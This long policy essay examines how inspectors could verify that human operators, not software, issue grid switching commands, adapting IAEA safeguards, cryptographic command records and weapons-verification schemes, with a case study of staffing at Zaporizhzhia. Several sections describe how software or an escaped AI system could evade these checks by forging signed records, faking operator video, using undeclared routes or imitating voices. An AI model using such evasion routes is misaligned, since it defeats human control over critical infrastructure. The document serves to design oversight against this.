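Door readers, occupancy sensors and console logins can together show that operator 17 spent the night at post 3, but not whether operator 17 or a program using the same login opened a breaker at 2:14 a.m. To establish that, an inspectorate would have to trace the command from the breaker back to a person.

The IAEA has had little reason to develop a method for showing that the people present issue the commands, because stolen plutonium is equally dangerous whether a person or a program ordered its removal. The closest proposal comes from researchers who want to ban autonomous weapons. IAEA practice is still a good starting point, since inspectors need to know every route a command can take before they can trace it.

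### Mapping the routes to a breaker

A state describes each nuclear facility on a standard form, the design information questionnaire. The IAEA checks that the answers contain everything it needs to plan inspections. Inspectors then visit the site to check that the plant matches its description, both when it is new and periodically afterwards. They keep the right to visit until the IAEA has verified that the facility is decommissioned. The state must update the form whenever it plans a change that matters for safeguards. The IAEA treats an unreported change of this kind as a possible anomaly, which might indicate diversion or misuse.

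During the examination the agency also draws up the essential equipment list, which names the equipment, systems and structures that the facility needs in order to operate.

The questionnaire for the invented control centre might show five ways to operate breaker 42, which connects a data centre to the network:

- the five operator consoles, which send commands through a central server
- a backup control room in another town
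- a maintenance connection for the company that supplied the control software
- a protective relay at the substation
- a switch at the substation that repair crews use by hand

The essential equipment list would include the server, the relay, the gateway (a computer at the substation that passes commands to the breaker) and every device through which an outside connection enters.

Inspectors could follow the cables from the breaker back to the control room. During planned maintenance, they could ask an operator to open the breaker from each console, then have the company disconnect the declared routes one by one and check that no further commands arrive. This would show that the declared routes work as described, but it would not reveal a modem that someone switches on the following week.

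The IAEA comes closest to verifying how a plant is run at facilities that could separate neptunium or americium, two elements that might be usable in a nuclear explosive. At these facilities, it seeks direct confirmation that the state operates the plant as declared. A plant has to run its chemical process differently to separate another element, but software could take over the switching at a control centre without any visible change.

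### Recording who fired a weapon

Arms control has the same difficulty with drones, because a single aircraft can attack under remote control or autonomously, depending on its software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann warned that converting a weapon to full autonomy could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode. Altmann added in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that even armed forces that let inspectors read the control program could quickly upload a different version afterwards.

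The two physicists therefore proposed checking attacks after they happen. Their scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, the same kind of short digest that inspectors could use to check control software. It exposes any later change to a recording, and nobody can reconstruct a long recording from it. The scheme has five steps:

1. The control console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The identity codes could be stored in physical keys that these two people carry and that the weapon needs in order to work.
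2. A device on the console computes a hash of the recording from just before the operator selects a target until the firing command, and adds the time. The authors call the device a "glass box", not a black box, because its hardware and software would be open to everyone.
3. Another glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. It also receives the console's hash and time over the communication link.
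4. The treaty body collects the hashes and times during inspections or over a secure connection. The state keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, when the information no longer affects the fighting, the treaty body asks for some of the original recordings. It chooses them at random or because an attack looked suspicious. It then computes their hashes again and compares them with the codes it already holds.

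The console must also have recorded the command before the weapon fired. If the weapon fired at 10:00:05 and the console recorded the command at 10:00:09, that command did not cause the shot. The console's hash on the weapon shows that the two were in contact.

The scheme lets a state keep its tactics secret during a war while preventing it from rewriting the recordings later. Altmann expects the added cost to be negligible next to that of the weapons, since armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. Rival states that distrust each other's hash functions could use two at once. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) gives the example of using a Russian and an American standard in parallel, a combination that remains secure as long as either standard does.

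### Judging from the outside

The scheme depends on records that the state makes about itself. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) instead describes evidence that outsiders can collect. A weapon that reacts much faster than a person could may be acting autonomously, and hundreds of drones that respond together to events probably do not each have an operator. Investigators can also examine crashed drones. A drone that cannot receive remote commands was almost certainly operating autonomously, and one without specialised AI chips was probably incapable of doing so.

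This evidence is harder for a government to control but harder to interpret. Kallenborn acknowledges that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and that drones following programmed routes can look like an autonomous swarm. The two approaches work best together. Altmann lists unusually fast reactions and swarms too large for their operators as reasons to demand the recordings of an attack.

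Outsiders can observe a power grid too. If the control centre disconnected a city, neighbouring grid companies would notice the sudden change in power flows, whatever the centre's own log contained. If 40 breakers opened within three seconds, five operators could not have sent a separate command for each.

However, one operator could have started a stored sequence with a single click, so the staffing rule would have to specify whether one approval can cover 40 breakers. The rule could reasonably allow this if the operator has seen the full list and the software cannot add to it. Without such a limit, a company could ask an operator to approve "tonight's switching" at the start of each shift and leave the rest to the software.

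### One command at 2:14 a.m.

The weapons scheme can be adapted to a grid with a command record, a secured log that links a machine's action to the person and console that ordered it. Suppose operator 17 decides to disconnect the data centre supplied by breaker 42, which is on the list of commands reserved for people.

The operator selects the breaker on the console, and the gateway confirms the selection. A small device that the operator carries shows "open breaker 42" on its own screen, and the operator presses its button. The console then creates command record 8,306, which lists the operator's code, the console, the breaker, the action and the time, 2:14:11. The device signs this record.

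The console sends the command to the substation with the record's hash. The gateway stores the hash and opens the breaker at 2:14:12. A separate sensor on the line detects that the current has stopped. The console and the substation each send their hashes and times to the inspectorate, and the company keeps the full records.

In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the console sends its hash just after the shot, so inspectors have to rely on two clocks to establish the order of events. If the clocks at the control centre and the substation were three seconds apart, a one-second difference between their timestamps wouldn't establish which event came first. Sending the hash with the command avoids this problem, because the console has to make its record before the hash can exist, and the gateway can be set to store the hash before it moves the breaker.

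The console should add a long random number to each switching record before hashing it, because the records are short enough to guess. With 30 operators, five consoles, 400 breakers, two possible actions and 86,400 seconds in a day, there are about 10 billion possible records. A computer could quickly hash all of them and find the one that matches a stolen hash. Gubrud and Altmann expect a stolen database of hashes to reveal no useful intelligence, which is true for long video recordings but not for short switching records hashed without the random number.

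The table shows what inspectors might find when they compare the two ends.

| At breaker 42 | At the console | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Opened at 2:14:12, with the hash of record 8,306 | Record 8,306, operator 17, 2:14:11 | The command came through the declared console |
| Opened at 2:14:12, with no hash | No record | A relay, a repair crew or an undeclared route |
| Opened at 2:14:12, with no hash | A record from operator 17, 2:14:30 | Someone wrote the record afterwards |
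| Did not open | Record 8,306, operator 17, 2:14:11 | The breaker failed, or its sensor did |

#### An account of switching

The inspectorate could also balance these records over a month, much as the IAEA balances plutonium. Suppose the sensors register 640 breaker actions. Of these, 552 match console records, 61 match relay trips and 23 match the work orders of repair crews:

640 − (552 + 61 + 23) = 4

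Four actions have no known cause. The number of unexplained actions should be zero, unlike the amount of material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant, because breaker openings can be counted exactly. The IAEA would call the mismatch a discrepancy and ask for an explanation. The cause might be a faulty sensor, a missing work order, or software using a route that the state had not declared.

A computer could match the hashes every day without anyone opening the underlying records. Altmann's delay of up to about a year suits a war but would be far too slow for a staffing rule. With daily matching, the inspectorate would know about the four unexplained actions the next morning and could ask for those records first.

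The IAEA already has some facility operators commit to data before an inspection. A fuel plant may send daily figures for its receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors then arrive at short notice to compare the figures with what they find at the plant. Hashes would commit the control centre to its data in the same way, but the centre would keep the data itself.

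Relay trips are exempt from the rule, so a violator might disguise a software command as one. Modern relays store the currents and voltages they measured, and a real fault also disturbs the readings at neighbouring substations. A trip without such evidence should count as unexplained.

Gubrud and Altmann face a similar problem with defences against incoming missiles. They would exempt these systems if people supervise them, but if a person has time to react, the system should wait for a human decision until it must act for safety. The staffing rule could apply the same condition to automatic disconnections that are slower than protective relays, such as those that prevent a line from overheating over 20 minutes.

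#### Blocking commands that nobody approved

These records reveal a violation only after the breaker has moved. The gateway could instead refuse any reserved command that lacks a person's approval. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of check on AI agents in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The system would decide on each action separately rather than relying on a broad permission granted at the start.

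*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a suitable format for the records. Each signed record has a counter that only goes up, like the door reader's record numbers. The format also has separate marks for "the agent is acting within its permission" and "a human approved this specific action", and the second mark requires the person's own signature. A control centre could accept the first mark for routine balancing and require the second for reserved commands.

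Blocking unapproved commands is riskier than recording them, because the approval devices might fail during a blackout, when operators need to reconnect the network. The centre would need an emergency override that alerts the inspectorate whenever someone uses it. If a company used the override every week, it would in effect be exempting itself from the approval requirement without declaring it.

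### Records that are false from the start

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the glass box computed the hash, but the record could have been false from the start. For example, software in control of the console could issue a command under operator 17's login and create a record naming operator 17 as the source.

Gubrud and Altmann accept that tying a command to a particular person "is difficult" and claim only that a trail of evidence would be hard to forge. They rely on physical keys, video of the operator's hands, glass boxes that inspectors examine regularly, and the separate record on the weapon. Altmann adds that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

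The video is a weaker safeguard now that software can fake it. Computing the hash immediately still helps, because a forger must then have the fake ready when the breaker moves. But a program that controls the breaker could generate the video in advance, for example at midnight for an opening at 2:14 a.m.

The operator's separate device offers better protection. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) proved in *I-HITL* that if everything a person sees and sends passes through a computer controlled by an AI agent, no outside service can reliably distinguish the person's approval from one the agent has made up. Approval requires a trusted device that is beyond the agent's reach and can prove it generated its own key. Operator 17's device therefore needs its own screen and button. If it signed whatever the console sent, a compromised console could show the operator "open breaker 41" while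 sending the device "open breaker 42" to sign.

An operator could still lend the device to someone else. Breckenridge and colleagues note that only a biometric check at every approval would prevent this. A fingerprint reader on the device would add perhaps a second to each command. That delay is acceptable for disconnecting a data centre but less acceptable when an operator has to restore 50 lines after a blackout.

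The company itself may be the forger, and it has more options than an escaped AI system because it controls the building, the staff and the purchase of equipment. It could, for example, hide a motor that presses the button, which no signature could reveal. Both governments and the inspectorate would therefore have to examine the devices before use and take some apart at random.

### Actions that leave no record

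A record of switching is complete only if every breaker that matters has a sensor. Gubrud and Altmann propose registering all remotely operated weapons with the treaty body and inspecting the glass box on each, but a government could cheat by hiding a few unregistered drones.

Grid equipment is easier to cover because substations are large, stay in one place and are visible from the air. Rules for fixed sites may also be easier to negotiate, since IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons face severe political challenges.

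Coverage is still expensive, but the inspectorate could miss important actions if it saved money by fitting sensors only to the breakers on the reserved list. Suppose 60 of the region's 400 breakers are on the list. A program could cut off the same data centre by opening two unmonitored breakers further up the line, or by instructing a power station to reduce its output until the centre had to disconnect customers. Before choosing where to put sensors, the inspectorate would need to work out which combinations of unmonitored actions have the same effect as a reserved command, much as the IAEA analyses the paths to weapon material.

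Telephone orders leave another gap, because software could imitate operator 17's voice and ask a repair crew to open breaker 42 by hand. The account would list the action as crew work, and a person would have operated the switch, but software would have given the order. Crews could prevent this by calling the control room back or requiring an approval from the operator's device before they operate a reserved breaker.

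Outside evidence of the kind Kallenborn describes is most useful here because it does not depend on the company's sensors. If a neighbouring grid company records a sudden loss of load at 2:14 a.m. and the centre reports no switching at that time, the inspectorate has reason to think the centre's records are incomplete. Outside observers might miss small actions. The neighbouring company could also belong to a hostile government with a reason to lie, so the inspectorate should ask the centre about the discrepancy before drawing a conclusion.

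### Presence, command and judgement

Even complete and truthful records would not show whether the operator made a decision. An operator can be present while software issues the commands, or can issue every command but only carry out decisions made by software. The table shows what each kind of evidence can establish.

| Claim about operator 17 | Best evidence | How it can be true but empty |
|---|---|---|
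| Was at post 3 | Identity check and occupancy sensor | The console controls nothing |
| Gave the command | Signed record that matches the breaker's | The operator approves whatever appears |
| Used judgement | Response times, rejected proposals, tests | The operator has learned what inspectors measure |

Negotiators on autonomous weapons have argued for years over what human control requires. According to Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the United States objects that focusing on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real challenges. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) considers it a key part of meaningful control that users understand how a system works. It wants states to keep provisions on this in a draft text that refers to a "chain of human command and control".

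Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. Under their standard, the operator may also have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to begin the attack. Many grid control systems already require separate steps to select a breaker and to operate it, so the requirement for two actions would transfer easily.

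The ban on relying on machine assessment would not work for a regional grid, because nobody can see the grid directly and operators depend on software that turns thousands of measurements into a picture of the network. A workable rule would require only that operators can see the raw measurements for the lines involved, learn why the software recommends an action, and have enough time to reject it.

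Command records can at least reveal suspicious habits. Suppose operator 17 approved all 180 of the software's proposals in a month, typically within two seconds. The speed is worrying because two seconds is barely enough time to read the breaker's number. The perfect approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness. If the software is right 99 per cent of the time, there is a 16 per cent chance that all 180 proposals were correct, in which case a careful operator would also have approved them all.

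Over a year, the same operator would see 2,160 proposals, of which about 22 should be wrong. Approving all 22 would be hard to explain. But this test becomes less useful as the software improves. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, most operators would go a year without seeing a wrong proposal, and their records would look the same whether or not they were paying attention.

Inspectors could instead insert bad proposals into a training simulator and count how many the operators reject. If operators reject 18 of 20 bad proposals in the simulator but approve every proposal within two seconds in the control room, they know how to judge a proposal but probably aren't doing so at work. Interviews might help explain why. A company could prepare its operators for the simulator, so inspectors should write the test cases themselves and change them every time.

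The technical schemes are not presented as solutions to this problem. Breckenridge and colleagues expressly leave aside whether people engage with requests or merely rubber-stamp them. Gubrud and Altmann's recordings would show what information an operator had, but not how the operator interpreted it.

For a staffing rule, an operator's power to refuse a command in an emergency may matter more than careful judgement on an ordinary night, and inspectors can test that power directly. They could, without warning the company, ask an operator to reject a scheduled command to open a breaker, then watch the breaker. If it stays closed, the refusal worked on that route. If it opens anyway, someone or something else can give the command.

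## Sending inspectors: complementary access and the Zaporizhzhia mission

An inspector has to be in the control room to ask an operator to refuse a command and then watch the breaker. The IAEA's nearest model for this kind of visit is complementary access under the Additional Protocol. Its rules are better suited to searching for uranium than to checking a night shift, and a staffing treaty would have to change several of them.

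### When the IAEA can ask for access

Under the IAEA's model text, inspectors may not check a state's protocol declarations "mechanistically or systematically". They need one of three grounds for a visit:

- At nuclear sites and some other declared places, they may visit selectively to make sure that no undeclared material or activity is present.
- Elsewhere, they may visit to resolve a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in it.
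- At a decommissioned facility, they may confirm that nobody can still use it.

The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice, unless inspectors want to see another part of a site in conjunction with an inspection or a design check there. In that case two hours is enough, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency gives notice in writing, including the reasons for the visit and what the inspectors will do. If the visit concerns a question or inconsistency, the state normally gets a chance to explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

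Visits take place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. State officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. The state has three months to reject any inspector the agency proposes, and the text does not require a reason.

Complementary access is a small part of the IAEA's fieldwork, but the agency relies on it particularly to detect activities that a state has not declared. Inspectors used it in 183 of their 3,011 field verifications in 2018, up from 140 in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The overall total has changed little since. The IAEA carried out 3,136 verifications in 2023, and Xinhua reported nearly 3,000 for 2025. The later figures don't list complementary access separately.

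A staffing inspectorate would need far more visits. At the invented control centre, 59 random checks a year would probably expose habitual understaffing. That is about a third of all the complementary access carried out worldwide in 2018. One hundred such centres would need 5,900 checks a year, roughly twice as many as the IAEA's field verifications of every kind. The inspectorate would therefore have to do most of its checking with instruments and records, and use visits to test them.

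### What inspectors may do when they arrive

At a nuclear site, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals. At some other places they may also count items and examine records of nuclear material. Any other method must be objective, technically feasible and approved by the Board of Governors.

The list does not include questioning staff. Inspectors routinely talk to plant staff, but the protocol gives them no express right to interview an operator in private. When the agency wanted access to individuals in Iran in 2005, it told its Board that such access went beyond what Iran's safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol formally required.

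Environmental sampling is one reason inspections can work even when the agency gives a day's notice. Inspectors wipe a surface with a very clean cloth, and a laboratory examines the dust, down to single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A state could remove a machine overnight but would find it much harder to remove every trace of what the machine had processed. During complementary access in 2019 and 2020, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran, and it was still seeking an explanation in 2025.

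An operator's absence leaves no residue to sample, which also matters in the search for undeclared sites. The protocol lets the agency name any location in a state for environmental sampling. Where the agency has no other ground for access, inspectors must take samples first, and they may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the question. Inspectors looking for a secret second control room would have nothing to sample, so a staffing treaty would have to let them start by looking around and tracing cables.

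### Rewriting the rules for a control room

With 24 hours' notice, three shifts would start at the control centre before the inspectors arrived, and a company with 30 authorised operators could easily find five for the shift on duty at that point. Two hours' notice would hardly be better. If the nearest off-duty operator lives 30 minutes away, the notice and any delay at the gate must total less than 30 minutes, or the company can fill an empty post before the inspectors get in.

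Limiting access to regular working hours would do even more damage. If the phrase meant nine to five on weekdays, inspectors could visit during about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 23 per cent, and would never see a night shift. A government could argue in good faith for this reading. The treaty should therefore state that every hour is a working hour at a facility that runs day and night.

| | Complementary access | Visit under a staffing rule |
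|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 24 hours, or two in conjunction with another visit to the site | None before inspectors reach the gate |
| Hours | Regular working hours, unless the state agrees otherwise | Any hour of any day |
| Questions to the state | Normally before the visit | After the visit |
| Escorts | Allowed, if they cause no delay | The same, but inspectors need not wait for one |
| Activities | Observation, samples, radiation detectors, seals, some records | Observation, identity checks, comparison of equipment and logs, interviews |
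| Protection of secrets | Managed access | Managed access, with the details agreed in advance |

Governments have already accepted unannounced visits in other parts of the safeguards system. According to the IAEA's glossary, a comprehensive agreement lets the agency make some of its routine inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. A staffing visit would also be unannounced, but would have the wider reach of complementary access.

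Surprise also depends on how inspectors travel. If they flew in for one week each month, the government would see them land and could tell every control centre to fill its posts, then relax for the other 40 weeks of the year. The Additional Protocol requires a state to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so they do not have to apply before every trip. Inspectors who lived in the country would be harder to anticipate, if nobody followed them from their homes.

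### A visit at 2:40 on a Sunday morning

Suppose three inspectors arrive at the control centre's gate at 2:40 a.m. on a Sunday. They give the guard a written notice stating that the visit is a random check and listing their planned activities. The guard will phone the control room, and no rule can prevent this warning. The company has ten minutes under the treaty to bring the inspectors inside. One inspector stays at the staff entrance and records anyone who comes in later.

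At 2:50 the other two inspectors reach the control room and find five people at the five posts. The shift roster lists operators 4, 9, 17, 22 and 28. The inspectors check fingerprints against their own signed copy of the register. Four people match the roster, but the fifth is operator 11, who is on the register and agreed on Saturday to swap shifts with operator 28.

An authorised person therefore filled the post, and the company's mistake was failing to report the swap. This is a minor discrepancy, but inspectors should record it because a stand-in is harder to notice when a company often reports the wrong names. They should also check that operator 11 is not carrying operator 28's approval device.

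The inspectors next compare the equipment with the declared design. The design shows five consoles, but they count six. The shift supervisor says the sixth is a training terminal that cannot send commands, but its network cable runs to the same cabinet as the others.

The terminal could be an undeclared route to the breakers. The inspectors photograph the cable and note the terminal's serial number. After the company disconnects the plug, they seal it and ask for an explanation. A technician may have used the wrong socket after a repair. If so, the work order and the network logs should show the same date.

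Inspectors would not have time to examine everything at 3 a.m. They could choose one console at random and check its hardware and software thoroughly, then look at the seals on the disabled controller. They and the supervisor would sign a list of what they examined and found before the inspectors leave. The IAEA has up to 60 days to tell a state what its inspectors did during complementary access. A copy the same night would be better here, because memories of a shift fade and the company may overwrite its local logs.

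The inspectorate can later compare that night's door records with what the inspectors saw. If the door reader logged operator 28, it may have accepted the wrong name on other nights too.

#### Keeping the screens covered

Managed access lets a state protect secrets while inspectors work. A state may ask for it to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The state may cover a machine, for example, but the arrangements must still allow the agency to give credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared material or activity.

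The closest nuclear precedent for inspecting a control room is the limited frequency unannounced access that the IAEA uses at some centrifuge plants. Inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice and can look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. The arrangement protects details of the enrichment technology, which both the plant's owner and the inspectors have reason to keep from spreading.

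States can tell the IAEA in advance which places may need managed access. For unannounced visits this would have to be compulsory, because a company that waited until inspectors arrived to decide what to hide could delay them for hours. US sites already do some of this preparation. According to LegalFix's *Section 784.4*, a location expecting complementary access identifies any export-controlled technology or national security information there, and can ask for a government team to help at no charge.

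The control centre could fit each console with a cover that hides the network diagram but leaves a strip visible at the top with the console's number, the operator's login and the time. Operators have to keep watching the network, so the company would cover one console at a time while a colleague took over that console's work. The centre could blank the wall display for a few minutes, or the inspectors could stand where they cannot read it.

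The inspectors still have to test whether a covered console controls anything. One way to do this without revealing anything about the network is to install a harmless test device, such as a lamp at a substation, that operators can switch on from any console. An inspector picks a console and asks the operator to flash the lamp three times, and a camera at the substation confirms the flashes.

The lamp is also weak evidence, because the company could leave it connected to the console and give software sole control of the breakers. Inspectors would sometimes have to watch a real switching command, which would reveal the name of one breaker. The state could list 50 breakers whose names it is willing to reveal, and the inspectors could choose one. If the state refused even that, its secrecy would prevent the inspectors from determining whether human operators control the breakers.

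### The IAEA team at Zaporizhzhia

The closest real test of observing control-room staff is at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Russian forces took control of the plant in March 2022, and the IAEA has kept a team there since that September to monitor nuclear safety and security. The team has had to judge whether the people in six reactor control rooms could do their jobs, and the plant's managers had reasons to control what the team learned. The team's work is not complementary access, and it has no staffing treaty to enforce.

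Before the war, the Zaporizhzhia plant employed about 11,500 people. Yevgeny Balitsky, the governor installed by Russia, said that 3,000 to 3,500 were enough to keep it safe while it was not supplying the grid, according to World Nuclear News' *Staff levels at Zaporizhzhia in spotlight*. By November 2023, after 14 months at the plant, the IAEA team was collecting information on the operating staff's condition, training and licensing under Russian rules.

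On 1 February 2024 Russia barred the last Energoatom employees from the Zaporizhzhia plant, which the Ukrainian company had run before the occupation. Davenport (2024), in *Russia Bars Ukrainian Operators From Zaporizhzhia*, reports that there were 120 of them and that Russia had earlier pressed Ukrainian staff to sign contracts with Rosatom, its state nuclear company. Russia told the IAEA that it had enough people without them and had to exclude them to run the plant under Russian regulations.

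IAEA head Rafael Grossi visited a week later. Managers told him they had enough staff for shut-down reactors and were still recruiting. The IAEA reported that its experts could now visit all the main control rooms, but Grossi complained about suggestions that they should "look but not talk."

#### Six control rooms and no conversation

By May 2024 the plant was reporting about 5,000 staff, up from a year earlier but less than half the pre-war number. It had 800 vacancies. It told the IAEA that Rosatom normally uses fewer people than Ukrainian plants do, and that the plant had all the authorised control-room operators it needed while the reactors were shut down.

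IAEA experts visited all six control rooms that month and watched the staff at work, but could not talk freely to them. The IAEA said that this reduced its ability "to fully assess staff experience and expertise". By then it had kept people at the plant for 20 months, so a lack of time on site was not the obstacle.

The experts found some evidence of competence without interviews. They observed an emergency drill in which staff dealt with a broken pipe at a pond that supplies cooling water, and judged that the staff responded effectively. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they also watched control-room operators train on simulators. These observations show what people can do when they know they are being watched, but not how they came to be there or what would happen to them if they refused an order.

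The simulator visit also showed how broader authorisations can make a staff shortage look smaller. Each operator had previously been licensed for either units 1 to 4 or units 5 and 6, but managers told the IAEA that they were extending these authorisations to all six units. This may be sensible when every reactor is shut down, and the additional training was meant to prepare operators for the unfamiliar units. But each operator could now fill posts in more control rooms, so the number of people available for any one post rose without any hiring. A staffing register would need to show which posts each operator could fill, when the authorisation changed and what training accompanied the change.

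#### Grossi's later judgement

In April 2026 Grossi told a press briefing in Kyiv that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown", the state in which a reactor is cool and no longer producing power. Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026) reported that Energoatom disagreed, saying that only 22 of the 159 licensed specialists who could operate the reactors before the war were left, and that this was far below a safe number.

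Both statements can be accurate. Energoatom was counting people with Ukrainian licences, while Grossi was judging whether the staff now at the plant could look after reactors that were not running. A shut-down reactor needs fewer operators, and people with Russian authorisations may have the necessary skills. In his reported remarks, Grossi did not say whether IAEA experts could by then speak freely to control-room staff, so it is unclear how much he based his judgement on conversations with them.

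Energoatom also accused Russia of detaining, coercing and torturing employees. It said some had faced physical pressure to sign Rosatom contracts and one had died after being beaten in a police station for refusing to cooperate. The Ukrainian rights group Truth Hounds counted at least 78 detained power-plant workers. Energoatom is a party to the dispute, but accusations this specific justify interviewing staff in private.

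Grossi said he was looking at nuclear safety and leaving political considerations aside. That is defensible for a mission meant to prevent an accident, because a frightened operator may still keep a cooling pump running. A staffing inspectorate could not leave politics aside in the same way, because the staffing rule exists so that people can refuse a command. Even a well-qualified operator does not provide that protection if they expect to be beaten for refusing.

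Two authorities also disagree about who may work at the plant. IAEA's *Update 297* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the Russian regulator was inspecting units 1 and 2 before deciding on new operating licences, and that the Ukrainian regulator had issued the existing ones. Arms Control Today's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* reported that the United States and Russia had since proposed different arrangements for controlling the plant and that Ukraine opposed both.

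Inspectors cannot settle that kind of dispute with a register. If two governments each gave the inspectorate a list of authorised operators for the same control room, inspectors could report how many people present appeared on each list, but not how many were authorised until the treaty's members had decided which list was valid. The treaty should therefore name the authorising body for every facility and set rules for changes of control, including illegal ones.

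#### The plant in late 2026

The operators have become targets. In July 2026 Grossi condemned the reported killing of the plant's chief engineer, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026). The plant's director told the IAEA team that a drone exploded in August at a bus stop staff used on their way to work, killing one person and seriously injuring three. Xinhua's *IAEA condemns attack targeting Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant staff* (2026) reported 16 casualties in total. RIA Novosti's *Гросси решительно осудил атаки на сотрудников ЗАЭС* (2026) reported that Grossi again condemned deadly attacks on the staff on 9 November.

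The plant was still in a precarious position in late November. It had just lost its only external power line and was relying on diesel generators for the 28th time since the war began. All six reactors were in cold shutdown, and IAEA experts were still on site. Staff had turned off the site's heating to save fuel and were running some cooling equipment only periodically. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) quotes Grossi as saying that the conditions "underline the challenges facing staff at the site".

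These conditions could leave a control centre understaffed within days. A team that was large enough in April might be too small for a winter emergency, particularly if some members had been killed or were afraid to travel to work. An inspectorate that certified staffing once a year would miss such a change, so it would need to reassess after an attack, a long blackout or the loss of senior staff.

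Inspectors can also lose contact with their headquarters. Earlier in 2026 the IAEA could not communicate with its team at the plant for about 12 hours, according to Babel's *Communication with the IAEA team at the Zaporizhzhia NPP was lost*. The Additional Protocol requires states to protect inspectors' communications and lets the agency use satellite links after consulting the state. A staffing inspectorate would need the same right and a backup link independent of the facility's power supply.

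### Asking the operators

IAEA experts at Zaporizhzhia could see people at the controls, but had to talk to these operators to judge their experience and whether they were free to act on it. A staffing treaty should therefore include a right to interview operators in private, which the Additional Protocol lacks.

Inspectors can test an operator's experience better through an interview than by checking a licence. An inspector might show operator 17 the record of the command that opened breaker 42 at 2:14 a.m. and ask why it was necessary. An operator who made the decision should be able to describe the state of the network, the alternatives and what would have happened if the breaker had stayed closed. One who can say only that the software recommended it may have approved the command without thinking. A single bad answer may only reflect a poor memory, so inspectors should ask about several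 recent decisions.

The operator would have to answer in person and without an earpiece, because software could otherwise supply good answers in real time. Inspectors should bring their own interpreter, since a company interpreter could improve a weak answer or report a dangerous one.

Pressure on operators is harder to detect than inexperience. If inspectors interview only the operator who seems nervous, the company will know whom to blame for whatever the inspectors learn. Inspectors should therefore ask every operator the same questions and give each the same amount of time. Thirty 20-minute interviews would take ten hours, spread over several shifts. Operators could attend at the end of their shifts so that no post is left empty.

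Random visits alone would not reach every operator. Each shift has five of the 30 operators. If the crews were mixed at random, 12 visits a year would still miss about three operators. A company could also put the people it trusted least on leave when it expected inspectors. The inspectorate should compare its interview list with the register and arrange to meet anyone it has missed.

Survey researchers have a method for asking about things people are afraid to admit. Each operator tosses a coin where nobody else can see it. If it lands heads, the operator answers "yes" whatever the truth; otherwise, they answer honestly whether anyone has pressured them not to refuse a command. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" was prompted by the coin or by real pressure, so the company has no grounds to punish the person who gave it.

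If nobody at the control centre is under pressure, about 15 of the 30 operators should answer "yes". If 12 were under pressure, the expected number would rise to 21, and chance alone would produce 21 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Pressure on fewer than 12 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The method works much better across a whole country. Among 3,000 operators at 100 centres, inspectors could expect to notice pressure on about 110, or less than 4 per cent, although they could not tell where those people worked.

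The coin method still depends on operators believing that the coin protects them. Some will suspect a hidden camera and answer "no" regardless, which would make pressure look less common than it is. In ordinary interviews, frightened people may also repeat what their managers told them to say. Reassuring answers are therefore weak evidence that operators are free, but a detailed complaint that matches the command records deserves investigation.

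Former employees may speak more openly than current staff. In the register example, three operators resigned and one retired during the year, and the inspectorate could offer each of them an interview away from the site. Former employees may have grudges, or relatives who still work for the company, so inspectors should look for records that support or contradict their accounts. The 120 people excluded from Zaporizhzhia in February 2024 could have described how the control rooms worked until then, but not what happened there afterwards.

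The treaty would also have to settle what happens when a state forbids an interview. The IAEA treats denial of access to places or information it has a right to see as a possible anomaly, and states do sometimes deny access, as Iran has. At Zaporizhzhia, the experts could only report that they were not allowed to talk freely to the control-room staff. If a staffing treaty gave inspectors a right to interviews, preventing one would also be a possible anomaly that the state had to explain. Individual operators should remain free to decline, but they should tell the inspectors so in private, because a message from a manager would not show whose decision it was.

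## When continuity of knowledge is lost

If a state shuts out inspectors and turns off their instruments for months, the inspectors can no longer rely on what they verified earlier. The IAEA has had this problem in Iran since 2021, and an inspectorate that verifies staffing would need a plan for it.

### How the IAEA closes a gap

Continuity of knowledge needs a starting point, usually a measurement of an item on a known date, and evidence covering the whole time since. That evidence must show that the item is still the same one and that nobody has opened or altered it.

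A break in the evidence does not prove theft, because companies sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency. When this happens, they normally have to notify the IAEA by the fastest means available. According to the IAEA, only verifying the nuclear material itself finally resolves such an anomaly. Until inspectors can measure the material, they can "freeze" it, for example by sealing it where it stands.

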